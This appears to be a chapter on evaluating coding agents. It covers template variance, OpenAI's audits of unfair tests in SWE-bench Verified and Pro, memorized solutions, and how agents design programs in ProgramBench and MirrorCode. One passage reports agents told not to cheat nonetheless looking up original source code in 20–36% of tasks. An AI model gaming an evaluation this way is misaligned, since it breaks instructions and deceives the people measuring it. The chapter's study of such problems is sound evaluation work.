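Mahmud and colleagues changed the code around a task but not the instructions, and Zhou and colleagues' two prompts differed in detail as well as wording. Neither study therefore isolates the effect of wording. We still need a test that rewords an agent's skeleton while keeping the information, functions and hidden tests the same.

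### Using several templates

An evaluator can run that test as part of an ordinary evaluation by writing several versions of each skeleton. The versions must be equivalent. Messing requires them to have the same task, content inserted into the prompt, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring. For a skeleton, that means keeping the names the tests call, the types, the division into functions and every fact about the required behaviour. The evaluator can vary the phrasing of comments, the order of the stubs, the layout and the names of internal helpers.

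In the log summariser, the test calls only `summarise`, so these two stubs are equivalent:

```python
def top_error(entries: list[tuple[str, str]]) -> str | None:
    """Return the most frequent error message, or None if there is none."""
    pass

def commonest_error(entries: list[tuple[str, str]]) -> str | None:
    """Find the ERROR message that occurs most often.
    If the log has no errors, the result is None."""
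    pass
```

A version that mentions `Counter` or the rule about ties would not be, because it tells the agent something new.

Every model should then attempt the same tasks with the same set of templates, and the evaluator should compare models within each template. Here are invented scores for two models:

| Template | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 26% | 5 |
| 2 | 27% | 28% | −1 |
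| 3 | 30% | 25% | 5 |
| 4 | 24% | 27% | −3 |
| 5 | 28% | 24% | 4 |
| Mean | 28% | 26% | 2 |

An evaluator who had used only template 1 would have reported a five-point lead for model A. Across all five templates, the lead averages two points, with a standard error of 1.7. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.6 to 6.6, so the results don't show which model is better. The interval accounts for new wordings of the same tasks, but not for new tasks. To include those, the evaluator would also have to resample the tasks, keeping all of a task's results together.

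Comparing two models task by task can detect smaller differences between them, because a hard task lowers both scores and much of its effect cancels out. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), two models each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 problems. If the comparison ignores which problems each model solved, their scores must differ by 11 points to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance. Matching the results problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

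Zhou and colleagues see less value in repeated runs. They calculate that even unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval for their median model by only 14%. That figure applies to estimating one model's score on new problems, where most of the variation comes from differences in difficulty. When two models face the same problems, much of that variation cancels, and run noise makes up more of what remains. Repetition is therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating a single score.

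If the budget allows 20 attempts at each task, it is usually better to spend them on different wordings than on repeats of one. Mahmud and colleagues show why. Suppose an evaluator divides *R* attempts at a task equally among several versions and runs each version *K* times. The variance of the task's average score is

$$\frac{K\sigma^2+\nu}{R}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance between versions and $\nu$ is the run variance. The total number of attempts is fixed, so a larger *K* means fewer versions and a larger error. With the invented variances from the earlier example, $\sigma^2$ is 0.022 (template plus interaction) and $\nu$ is 0.050. Twenty versions run once each give a standard error of 6.0 points for the task, compared with 15.7 points for one version run 20 times.

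An evaluator who runs each version only once can't tell variation between wordings from variation between runs. A small pilot with two or three runs of each version can estimate both and show whether more templates are worth adding. Extra templates are especially useful when tasks are limited. In Messing's experiment on MMLU, the error of a single-prompt evaluation stopped falling once it had used all the available questions. Averaging over several wordings reduced the error further, to about half that of the single-prompt evaluation.

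The published result should include each model's mean score, its lowest and highest scores across templates, and the number of templates on which the leading model stayed ahead. Five templates give only a rough estimate of the template variance, so the individual scores are worth publishing too.

Averaging scores across templates makes sense only when the templates give the same help. To measure how TODO comments affect scores, an evaluator could write five versions of the named-interface prompt and five of the TODO prompt, average within each group, and compare the two averages. Averaging all ten together would hide the effect of the comments.

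## Audits of tests that expect names the prompt never gave

Leaving one name out of the prompt can make a task almost impossible to pass, while rewording a template usually moves an agent's score by a few points. In 2026, OpenAI audited two widely used benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, for problems like missing names. Only SWE-bench Pro's prompts include a separate interface, so its audit gives some idea of how much an interface helps.

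### The tasks that o3 kept failing

SWE-bench Verified was itself an attempt to remove unfair tasks from SWE-bench. In 2024, OpenAI had three developers review each of 1,699 tasks and excluded any task to which even one of them seriously objected. The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions. In one excluded task, a user had noticed that a function in scikit-learn, a machine learning library, ignored its `copy` setting. To pass, an agent had to make the function issue a deprecation warning in the exact words the library's developers chose in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

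Some of the 500 remaining tasks had the same flaw. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3, one of the company's older models, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised.

| Problem | Share of the 138 audited tasks | Number of tasks | Share of all 500 tasks |
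|---|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce implementation details that the prompt doesn't specify | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Tests check extra functionality that the prompt doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

OpenAI's audit found flaws in about 82 of the 138 tasks it covered, or 59.4%. That rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests are one reason a strong model fails. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, so the true number is probably somewhat higher.

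Even 16% is well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* cites from the research group's earlier work. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* had two language models compare each task's description with its tests, and flagged 117 of the 500 tasks (23%) as requiring something the description leaves open. It flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 published submissions solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those submissions solved, which is why nobody should extend the 59.4% to the rest of the benchmark.

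An audit that starts from failures will also tend to miss tests that are too lenient, because a wrong solution that passes them is counted as a success. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites, in which a patch passes the tests but violates a requirement they don't check.

In 2024, three reviewers checked each task but still missed some unfair tests. In an interview for Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, OpenAI researcher Olivia Watkins gives the plausible explanation that it's much easier to spot an unfair test by looking at a capable agent's best attempt than by thinking about the task in the abstract. The agents of 2024 produced few attempts good enough for this.

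### One line at the top of a test file

One audited task comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. Pylint includes Pyreverse, a tool that draws UML diagrams of a program's classes. In the bug report, a user complains that Pyreverse ignores type hints. For a parameter written as `a: str = None`, the user wants the diagram to show `a : String`.

An agent could fix this in several places, for instance in the code that writes the diagram. The hidden test file, however, contains this line:

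```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The original programmers added a helper function called `get_annotation` to Pyreverse's `utils.py`, but the bug report doesn't mention it. If the function is missing, Python raises an error at this line and never runs the tests below it, so an agent would fail even if its diagrams were perfect.

Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, took reference solutions, which are correct by definition, and withheld a single name that the tests used but the description didn't state. In 126 of 128 cases, the tests no longer compiled. For tasks like these, *A* in the earlier formula (the share of correct solutions that the tests accept) is close to zero for any agent that doesn't guess the name.

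Tests can also be unfair by checking for fixes the prompt never requested. Another audited task involves `nthroot_mod`, a function in the symbolic mathematics library SymPy that solves equations of the form $x^n \equiv a \pmod p$. According to the task's bug report, the function misses the solution $x = 0$ when *a* is divisible by *p*. The original programmers fixed this together with two other reported problems in the same function, and their tests cover all three. Models often made the requested fix but failed the tests for the other two problems.

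An interface would not have helped here, because the function already existed and the bug report named it. The prompt did not describe two-thirds of the work. By OpenAI's count, 26 of the 82 flawed tasks had this second kind of problem. Not all 49 tasks in the table's first row involve missing names either, since an implementation detail can also be a particular error message or return value.

### When memory supplies the name

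Some models passed tasks that looked impossible. In one Django task, the agent has to add a way to stop users from creating new records in a form meant for editing existing ones. The tests use a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement doesn't explicitly require. A programmer who named the parameter `allow_new` would fail the tests, even though the feature would work just as well.

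GPT-5.2 used the correct parameter name, `edit_only`. In its written reasoning, it described the parameter as "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and inferred that the code it was given might predate the change. It added the parameter because hidden tests would check the new behaviour. OpenAI points out that the model was drawing on knowledge of Django's release notes, and the parameter did arrive in version 4.1.

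So the task rewarded memory, because if two agents were equally good at reading Django's code and adding a feature to it, the one that remembered the release notes would pass. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told Latent Space that now that scores are so high, the benchmark has begun to measure how well an agent guesses a function's name.

It's harder to say how often models solved tasks from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, but some of those solutions could have been good guesses. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns to try to get them to reveal what they remembered. All three could reproduce parts of the original fix or the problem statement for at least some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

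These probes show what the models had stored, but a model that recites a patch when coaxed might not use it while working on the task. GPT-5 also had the correct patch and could have given hints, although a judge model checked the strongest examples for them. The `edit_only` transcript is more direct evidence because the model was doing the task at the time, but it is a single case.

If the prompt had included an interface naming `edit_only`, an agent would have gained nothing by remembering the name and would still have had to make it work. An agent that remembered the entire fix would have kept its advantage.

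### The audit of a benchmark that supplies interfaces

In February, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation five months later. By then, the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI had checked whether the models caused the remaining failures.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two separate reviews of 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. The filter looked at each task's instructions and tests and at models' attempts to solve it. In one review, AI agents with access to the project investigated each task several times, running tests and reading code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task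 and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI puts the share of broken tasks at about 30%.

These are percentages of the entire public benchmark, unlike the 59.4% from February. They could still be too low, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that got through the filter.

OpenAI sorts the problems into four main categories. The first two are the two main problems from the February audit under new names, so the Pylint and SymPy tasks are examples of them.

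| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests enforce implementation details that the prompt doesn't specify | Pylint's tests import `get_annotation` |
| Underspecified prompt | The prompt omits a requirement that the tests enforce and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer | SymPy's tests cover two problems that the prompt doesn't mention |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little, so an incomplete solution passes | Users of NodeBB, a web forum, should be able to register without an email address, but the tests always supply one |
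| Misleading prompt | The prompt points the agent towards behaviour that the tests reject | An Open Library prompt asks for one space where the test requires two |

The Open Library example comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. In another task, from Flipt, a system for switching software features on and off, the original programmers had mistakenly made the "is not one of" operator behave exactly like "is one of". They later corrected this, but the benchmark uses their earlier tests, so an agent that implements the operator correctly fails.

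The number of tasks in each category depends a good deal on who is judging. The engineers chose low coverage as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), compared with 4.1% (about 30) in the agent-assisted review. Faros AI, which sells a competing way to grade code, reports in *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first* that overly strict tests were the largest category. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, OpenAI published its findings for both benchmarks without saying which label each task received.

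### How much an interface can fix

Scale AI, which created SWE-bench Pro, has since published its own count of the defects. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report that 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the tasks that two AI-assisted audits had flagged, before a final review of the whole set. The team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. The last column of this table is an assessment of whether a fuller interface could have prevented each defect.

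| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded | Would a fuller interface help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something that the prompt doesn't state | 119 | 22 | Yes, if the missing detail is a name or signature |
| Prompt contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | Only if the contradiction is about a name or signature |
| Prompt gives away part of the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 | No, and it could make things worse |
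| Tests check too little, or check incidental details | 1 | 33 | No |
| Faulty grading software or environment | 228 | 19 | No |
| Miscellaneous | 15 | 6 | No |

For 223 of the 480 tasks, the only specific repair was to the files that control grading, often so that the grader would run only the relevant tests instead of the project's whole test suite. The total therefore doesn't mean that 66% of the tasks were unfair.

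The first row matters most for interfaces. In 141 tasks, almost a fifth of the benchmark, the main defect was that the tests depended on information missing from the prompt, even though the prompts already included requirements and interfaces. Most of the 119 repairs were short additions that gave an exact value, a piece of text, an order or a signature. Of these, we would normally expect an interface to include only the signature.

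In a task from Vuls, a program that looks for security flaws, the prompt left out an exact value. The agent has to make Vuls list the applications installed on a Mac. One test uses an application stored as `Sample.app` whose name Vuls can't read, and passes only if Vuls lists it as `Sample`. The prompt told agents to preserve application names exactly, so they reported `Sample.app` or an error message, and none passed. Dan and colleagues added a rule to the prompt about removing `.app`, and all five systems they then tested passed the unchanged hidden test.

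They report a similar pattern more widely. Of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 were not solved by any agent set-up in the earlier runs, and all the frontier systems now solve 15. The team also improved the grading software and tested some different models, so this isn't a controlled experiment. Still, it's good evidence that agents had been failing because they lacked information, not skill.

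The same audit shows that an interface can do harm by being wrong or by revealing too much. In a task from a project called WebClients, the interface lists an `Element` as a function's argument, but the test passes it a `Document`. Dan and colleagues discarded tasks whose tests depended on incidental details of the original programmers' solution, since a prompt that explained those details would have given the solution away. In a task from Tutanota, an encrypted email service, the original prompt identified the error-handling block to change and the function containing it. The repaired prompt specifies only which errors the rest of the program should receive.

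Comparing the two benchmarks doesn't show how much interfaces help. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* flagged 35% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which has interfaces, and 23% of those in SWE-bench Verified, which doesn't. But SWE-bench Pro's tasks involve larger changes, so a prompt can leave out more, and the paper couldn't measure how many of its flags there were false alarms. Deng and colleagues' ablation also suggests that SWE-bench Pro would have more unfair tasks if its prompts were shorter.

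Ding offers a more useful comparison of five benchmarks, looking specifically at names, file paths and exact values. A third or more of the tasks depend on an unstated detail when the descriptions are release notes or summaries written by a language model, but almost none do when people screen the tasks or write them to go with their tests. An interface seems to work best when somebody checks it line by line against what the tests use.

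### Whether agents can infer what is missing

A defender of these benchmarks could reply that professional programmers rarely receive complete instructions, so they read the surrounding code and follow the project's conventions. On this view, an agent that can't work out a missing name has failed a reasonable test of skill.

This is partly true, and OpenAI allowed for it in the second audit by giving its investigating agents access to each project, because nearby code often resolves an ambiguity in the prompt. The judges in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* saw only the descriptions and tests. In a trial on 94 tasks known to be fair, they flagged four. The tests for those four did require one choice among several, such as a particular order for a list, but nearly all the leading agents made that choice anyway.

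The Pylint example shows the limits of the defence. `get_annotation` is a natural name for a function that sits beside `get_visibility`, and OpenAI accepts that some models might think of it. But a naming convention helps only after the agent has decided to write a separate helper function and put it in that file, and an agent that puts the same code elsewhere hasn't broken any convention.

An agent can also fail a test by following the codebase's conventions. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* and *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* both discuss another Django task, in which a date field crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The bug report doesn't specify what should happen instead. For other invalid dates, the field returns whatever the user typed, so an agent that follows the existing code will do the same and fail the test, which accepts only the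 text `0-0-0`.

Unstated requirements seem to have a large effect on scores, which suggests that agents usually can't infer the missing details. Ding studied SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with chains of dependent tasks, and found that 25 of its 98 graded milestones have a test that depends on a name or path that the description doesn't state and an agent couldn't infer. The affected parts of the code failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without the problem. Some of the passes must be lucky guesses or memory, and others may come from mistakes in Ding's automatic classification, which was right about 89% of the time when it reported a problem.

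*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* approached the question from the other side, by regrading solutions that had already failed. This is close to the experiment that could explain SWE-bench Pro's ablation, but on SWE-bench Verified. It worked like this:

1. The researchers collected 2,186 failed patches for flagged tasks from the top 30 published submissions. Each had failed only the tests for the requested change and hadn't broken anything else.
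2. Claude Opus 5.5 edited the tests to remove requirements that the description left open, and it could refuse if it thought the tests were fair.
3. The researchers checked that the edited tests still rejected the unrepaired program and still accepted the original fix and the solutions that had passed before.
4. They ran the failed patches again.

Of the 2,186 patches, 61% now passed, though some of these may be wrong, since weaker tests let some bad patches through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen the tests of tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. In a fairer comparison, they gave the model the same instructions for both groups, withheld the judges' comments and allowed it to leave the tests unchanged. This time, 49% passed for flagged tasks and none for the others, because the model left every test in the second group unchanged. Even this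 comparison isn't fully independent, because the model that edited the tests, Claude Opus 5.5, was also one of the two judges.

If every patch that passed the second time counted as a success, each of the 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or 7 to 12 percentage points, and 28 of them would change rank. These figures are upper limits. Ding found that removing the affected tests from SWE-Milestone hardly changed the ranking of agents but shifted their scores on individual projects. Unstated requirements therefore seem to distort scores more consistently than rankings, which fits the earlier evidence that templates mostly reorder agents whose scores are close.

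None of this shows whether an agent that produces the right name inferred it or remembered it. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* proposes asking models for the missing detail with and without access to the project's code, and comparing models released at different times. A model that can produce `get_annotation` only after reading Pyreverse's code has probably inferred it. If a model produces `edit_only` from the bug report alone and older models can't, it more likely remembered the name.

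## What agents build when no skeleton is given

ProgramBench, which Yang and colleagues released in May 2026, avoids the problem of missing names by testing whole programs from the outside. The agent gets a working program without its source code and has to write one that behaves the same way. It chooses the language, files, functions and data structures, so the solutions also show how agents design software when they aren't given a design.

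### Rebuilding a program from the outside

ProgramBench has 200 tasks, ranging from small command-line tools to the video converter FFmpeg and the interpreter for the PHP language. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much of the work of preparing them. A task takes shape like this:

1. An agent compiles an open-source project, which turns its source code into a program that a computer can run.
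2. An agent explores the program and its source code and writes tests. Each test runs the program on some input and checks what a user could observe, such as the printed text, the files it creates or its exit code (a number that shows whether the program succeeded).
3. A filter discards any test that the original program doesn't pass reliably, and any test that a dummy program passes.
4. An agent strips out the source code, the tests and all details of the implementation. What remains is the compiled program, its user documentation, and files such as images that an agent couldn't reasonably make for itself.
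5. The agent under test reads the documentation, runs the program as often as it likes, and writes source code and a build script. It can't read the compiled file or use the internet.
6. The grader builds the agent's program and runs the hidden tests on it.

The agent solves a task only if its program passes every test, and the median task has 770 of them. On a sample of 100 projects, these tests ran an average of 79.7% of the program's lines, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests. But coverage was only 13% for Doxygen, which generates documentation from code.

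The researchers had good reason to block the internet. When they allowed access but told agents not to cheat, a panel of AI judges flagged cheating in 20% to 36% of tasks for three of the four models tested, mostly because the agent had looked up the source code.

### The command line is still an interface

Suppose the log summariser is a compiled program called `logsum`. Running it on the short log from the earlier examples gives this:

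```
$ ./logsum server.log
INFO 1
WARN 0
ERROR 2
Most frequent error: bad checksum
```

A hidden test could look like this:

```python
import subprocess

def test_summary(tmp_path):
    log = tmp_path / "server.log"
    log.write_text("09:14:02 ERROR disk full\n"
                   "09:14:05 INFO retrying\n"
                   "09:14:09 ERROR bad checksum\n")
    result = subprocess.run(["./logsum", str(log)],
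                            capture_output=True, text=True)
    assert result.returncode == 0
    assert result.stdout == ("INFO 1\nWARN 0\nERROR 2\n"
                             "Most frequent error: bad checksum\n")
```

This test would accept a Rust program with forty functions or a shell script with none. It would reject a program that printed "Top error" instead of "Most frequent error", or that put the counts on one line. The command's name, arguments, exact output wording and exit codes are still fixed, but the agent can find them out, unlike a function name that appears only in a hidden test.

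Yang and colleagues argue that this makes the tests fair, since an agent can run any command that a test runs and see the expected result. They also audited all 200 tasks and found that the tests used only documented options and subcommands. But the agent has to think of the right input. For example, `logsum` breaks ties alphabetically, and an agent will learn this only if it tries a log with a tie and notices which message comes out. In the TODO version, a comment stated the rule.

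The method works only for programs that run on their own. To test a library, an evaluator still has to name the public interface somewhere.

### Scores since the release

None of the nine models in the original paper solved any of the 200 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on six tasks (3.0%). Claude Opus 4.6 reached that level on 2.5% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1.6%. The other six models did not reach it on any task.

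Requiring a program to pass every test is a very strict standard. If a program had a 99% chance of passing each of 770 tests, and the tests were independent, it would pass them all about once in 2,300 attempts. At 99.9%, it would pass them all 46% of the time. In practice, one bug can break many tests, so failures cluster and the true odds are better. Even so, a program that does nearly everything right can easily count as a failure. The share of tests passed gives more credit for partial progress, but Yang and colleagues warn that it doesn't reliably track how much of a program works, since one failed test can point to a fundamental flaw.

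The number of solved ProgramBench tasks stayed at zero for six days. Then Lieret (2026), one of the benchmark's creators, announced in the post *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* that GPT-5.5 had solved a task at two of its reasoning settings. One solution was in C and the other in Python, and the tests accepted both. A skeleton in either language would have ruled out the other solution.

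Complete solutions remained rare. In July, *SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) put GPT-5.5's rate below 1%. Later work mostly reports the average share of tests passed, which depends heavily on the harness. In *Harness Pro*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents revise a harness over several rounds, using records of its past attempts, and then tested the result on 100 held-out tasks.

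| Model and starting harness | Tests passed, original harness | Tests passed, best revised harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with Codex | 60.3% | 69.6% |
| GLM-5.2 with Claude Code | 59.7% | 64.4% |

GPT-5.5's 9.3-point gain is larger than the 6.9 points that Golatkar and colleagues got by adding a skeleton to 20 ProgramBench tasks. The models and tasks differ, so this doesn't prove that the harness matters more than a skeleton. But it does mean we can learn very little about a skeleton's effect by comparing a score with a skeleton in one harness to a score without a skeleton in another. GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's strongest model, and current agents can probably do better than either figure.

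Agents in the original experiment submitted their work before reaching the limits of 1,000 steps and six hours in 98.1% of the 1,800 attempts, but none of those programs was fully correct. Yang and colleagues conclude that the limits didn't hold the models back. It also seems that the agents were bad at judging whether they had finished, or didn't try very hard to find out. GPT-5.4 ran a median of 17 commands per task, at an average cost of $0.33, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran 868 and cost $27.09.

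### Finding out what to build

The gap between these scores and those from Commit0 doesn't measure the effect of a skeleton, because the two benchmarks differ in too many other ways. Commit0's agents can read the tests, work only in Python and get a manual that describes the functions they have to write. ProgramBench's agents have to discover much of what the program does before they can copy it.

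Gomplate, one of the ProgramBench tasks, shows how hard this can be. The program fills in text templates and has a large library of built-in functions for mathematics, networking, encryption and so on. The documentation gives a few typical examples. In one attempt that Chen and colleagues describe, GPT-5.5 obtained the full list of function groups on its fourth turn. It never referred to six of the groups again, its final program left them out, and 126 tests failed. The agent had found the information and then lost track of it, which is hard to call a failure of design. A stub for every function would have made this less likely.

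SpecFirst tries to fix the problem by splitting the job between two agents. The first runs the program, tests edge cases, errors and combinations of options, and writes a specification of how the program behaves. The second writes the code from that specification. Across all 200 tasks and four models, this raised test pass rates by 6.9% to 21.3% compared with a single agent. Some of the gain may come from extra effort, since the first agent can take up to 1,000 steps of its own. But neither agent received outside help with the design, so the result is good evidence that much of ProgramBench's difficulty lies in finding out and recording what to build.

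*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) compares ProgramBench with Commit0, a skeleton benchmark. The researchers gave a lead agent a team of workers and varied which stages of the job it delegated to them. On ProgramBench, teams that shared only the planning scored as well as teams that also shared the coding and checking, at half the cost. On Commit0's 16 smaller libraries, sharing the coding helped most. The researchers attribute this to Commit0's skeleton having already settled how to divide up the program.

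That sounds like direct evidence that a skeleton takes over the agent's design work. But the planning workers on ProgramBench spent their time running the program and reporting what it did. With up to 16 of them, the score kept rising as the lead got more information about the program, whereas extra coders stopped helping after four. Workers on a much cheaper model were also useful as planners, even though they lowered the score when they wrote code. All this fits a shortage of information at least as well as a shortage of design skill. Commit0 reduces the need for both, so the contrast can't separate them. (It is also a weak comparison statistically, since Samway and colleagues note that Commit0's small set is nearly solved and that models have probably trained on its libraries.)

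Golatkar and colleagues' 20 tasks come closest to a comparison in which only the skeleton changes. The gain they report is much smaller than the gap between typical scores on skeleton benchmarks and ProgramBench's headline score of zero.

### The same idea with a bigger budget

MirrorCode, a benchmark of 25 programs from Epoch AI and the evaluation organisation METR, uses nearly the same set-up but gets very different results. The agent again has documentation and a program that it can run but not read, and must design the whole replacement. To solve a task, its replacement's printed output must match the original's exactly on every test.

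At MirrorCode's launch, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56%, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Of the benchmark's 25 programs, 17 had at least one perfect attempt and four more had an attempt that scored over 99%, according to the benchmark's paper as quoted in *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026).

Claude Opus 4.7 is the model that solved nothing on ProgramBench. It can't have been unable to design a program without a skeleton, or it would have failed here too. Several differences could explain the gap:

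| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Agent chooses | Evaluator assigns |
| Tests during the work | All hidden | About two-thirds visible |
| Limits | 6 hours and 1,000 steps | Up to 10 billion tokens and 7 days on the current leaderboard |
| Example of cost | $3.81 per task on average for Claude Opus 4.7 | $2,600 for one attempt at one of the largest programs |

The visible tests probably matter a good deal. They show the agent which inputs the graders care about, and Epoch AI gives it a tool to run them at any time, so it can always check its progress. The tests partly guide the agent as a skeleton's empty functions would, but without prescribing any of the code. The hidden third of the tests keeps an agent from passing by storing the right answer for every test it has seen.

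In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a program of about 16,000 lines for working with evolutionary trees, in 14 hours at a cost of $251. Epoch AI's researchers believe a human engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests but failed on an obscure command for editing dates, so strictly they don't count as solutions, and they wouldn't have on ProgramBench either.

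The programs are public, so models have probably seen their source code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorization and found that agents rebuilt some programs the models showed no sign of having memorized, and failed to rebuild others they seemed to have memorized. Memorization can't explain all the successes, though it may have helped. ProgramBench has the same weakness.

### Whether ProgramBench tests design

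Yang and colleagues present ProgramBench as a test of both coding and software design, which they take to mean deciding which abstractions to introduce, how to divide a program into modules and how the modules should communicate. They criticize Commit0, NL2Repo-Bench and similar evaluations for giving agents a skeleton of classes and method headers to fill in, so that models are "never actually tested on their software design capabilities".

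The claim about skeletons is largely right, though "never" is a little strong because an agent working on Commit0 designs its own private helper functions. The claim about ProgramBench is harder to accept. Its agents do have to design something, but the score depends only on how the finished program behaves. A bad design lowers the score only if it leads to wrong output, so one enormous function that printed the right text would get full marks. The original programmers had also decided what the program should do, which commands it should have and how it should respond to mistakes. Someone who asks an agent for new software usually needs help with those decisions too.

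One of the paper's experiments shows a design decision affecting scores. The researchers reran the benchmark and required every agent to use a different language from the original program's, which they expected to make copying from memory harder. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the other models barely changed. Agents wrote 51% of their programs in Python under this rule, up from 36% when they could choose any language.

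The GPT models had therefore not been choosing the languages that suited them best, so a restriction happened to help them, which is possible under Golatkar and colleagues' formula.

### Short programs in a few files

The solutions are better evidence about design than the scores. Yang and colleagues compared 207 programs that passed at least 75% of their tests with the human-written originals.

| Median | Originals | Agents' programs |
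|---|---|---|
| Code files | 15 | 3 |
| Lines of code | 3,068 | 1,173 |
| Levels of folders | 2 | 1 |

The agents tended to put all their code in one or a few top-level files. Sixty percent of their programs had one to three code files, and 85% were shorter than the original. The agents' programs also had far fewer functions than the originals. The originals in the next table differ from row to row because each model reached 75% on a different set of tasks.

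| Model | Functions in original | Functions in agent's program | Lines per function in original | Lines per function in agent's program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 133 | 39 | 25 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 182 | 44 | 24 | 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 10 | 26 | 42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88 | 9 | 24 | 26 |

Yang and colleagues describe the pattern as fewer, longer functions. That description fits Gemini 3.1 Pro better than Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini's functions were 62% longer than those in the original code, while Opus's were only 16% longer, so Opus had fewer functions mainly because it wrote less code.

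The agents' programs are probably shorter partly because they lack some of the originals' functionality. They could fail up to a quarter of their tests, and the tests don't cover every line of the originals. The choice of language also affects length, since only half of all attempts used the original's language, and Python, the most common choice, usually needs fewer lines than C or Rust. The sample also leans towards small programs. Its median original has 3,068 lines, compared with 8,635 for the whole benchmark, so we know less about how agents organise large programs, where organisation matters most.

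The agents' layout is harder to explain away than the shortness of their programs, because a short program can still be sensibly divided into modules. Whether the layout is bad depends on what the program is for. The median project in ProgramBench is nearly eight years old and has had 22 contributors. People divide a program into modules partly so that several of them can work on it at once and a newcomer can change one part without reading the rest. Neither reason applies to an agent that writes a program in one sitting for a grader that will run it and then discard it. A sensible programmer might also produce three files and 1,173 lines under those conditions.

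Some evidence suggests that agents write compact programs out of habit as well as good sense. GPT-5.4 typically wrote nearly all of its code in a single turn, and in 39.5% of its attempts it never modified an existing file. A programmer with hours left and a program that still failed tests would normally revise it, whether or not layout affected the grade. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 modified files 18.3 times per attempt on average and still wrote few functions, so the tendency towards compact programs doesn't come only from rushing.

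### Graders that read the code

If agents write compact programs because nothing rewards a better structure, grading structure should change the code they write, or at least lower their scores. A few newer benchmarks grade code quality as well as behaviour.

Snorkel AI (2026), a company that builds data and evaluations for AI developers, reports two scores for its Senior SWE-Bench. The basic solve rate counts solutions that pass tests of their behaviour. The "tasteful" solve rate also considers code quality, including whether the solution is bloated and whether it follows the project's practices. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a basic solve rate of 62.1%. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 leads Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding Leaderboards* with a tasteful solve rate of 39.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 36.8%. The basic and tasteful scores come from different models and perhaps slightly different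 sets of tasks, so the gap of about 23 points is only a rough guide. But a newer model is unlikely to be that much worse at writing working programs, so many solutions that behave correctly must be failing on quality.

The coding company Cognition bases the whole grade in *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) on a similar judgement, which is whether a project's maintainer would merge the agent's change into the project's code. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the benchmark as one of the two coding tests in the company's current index of model ability.

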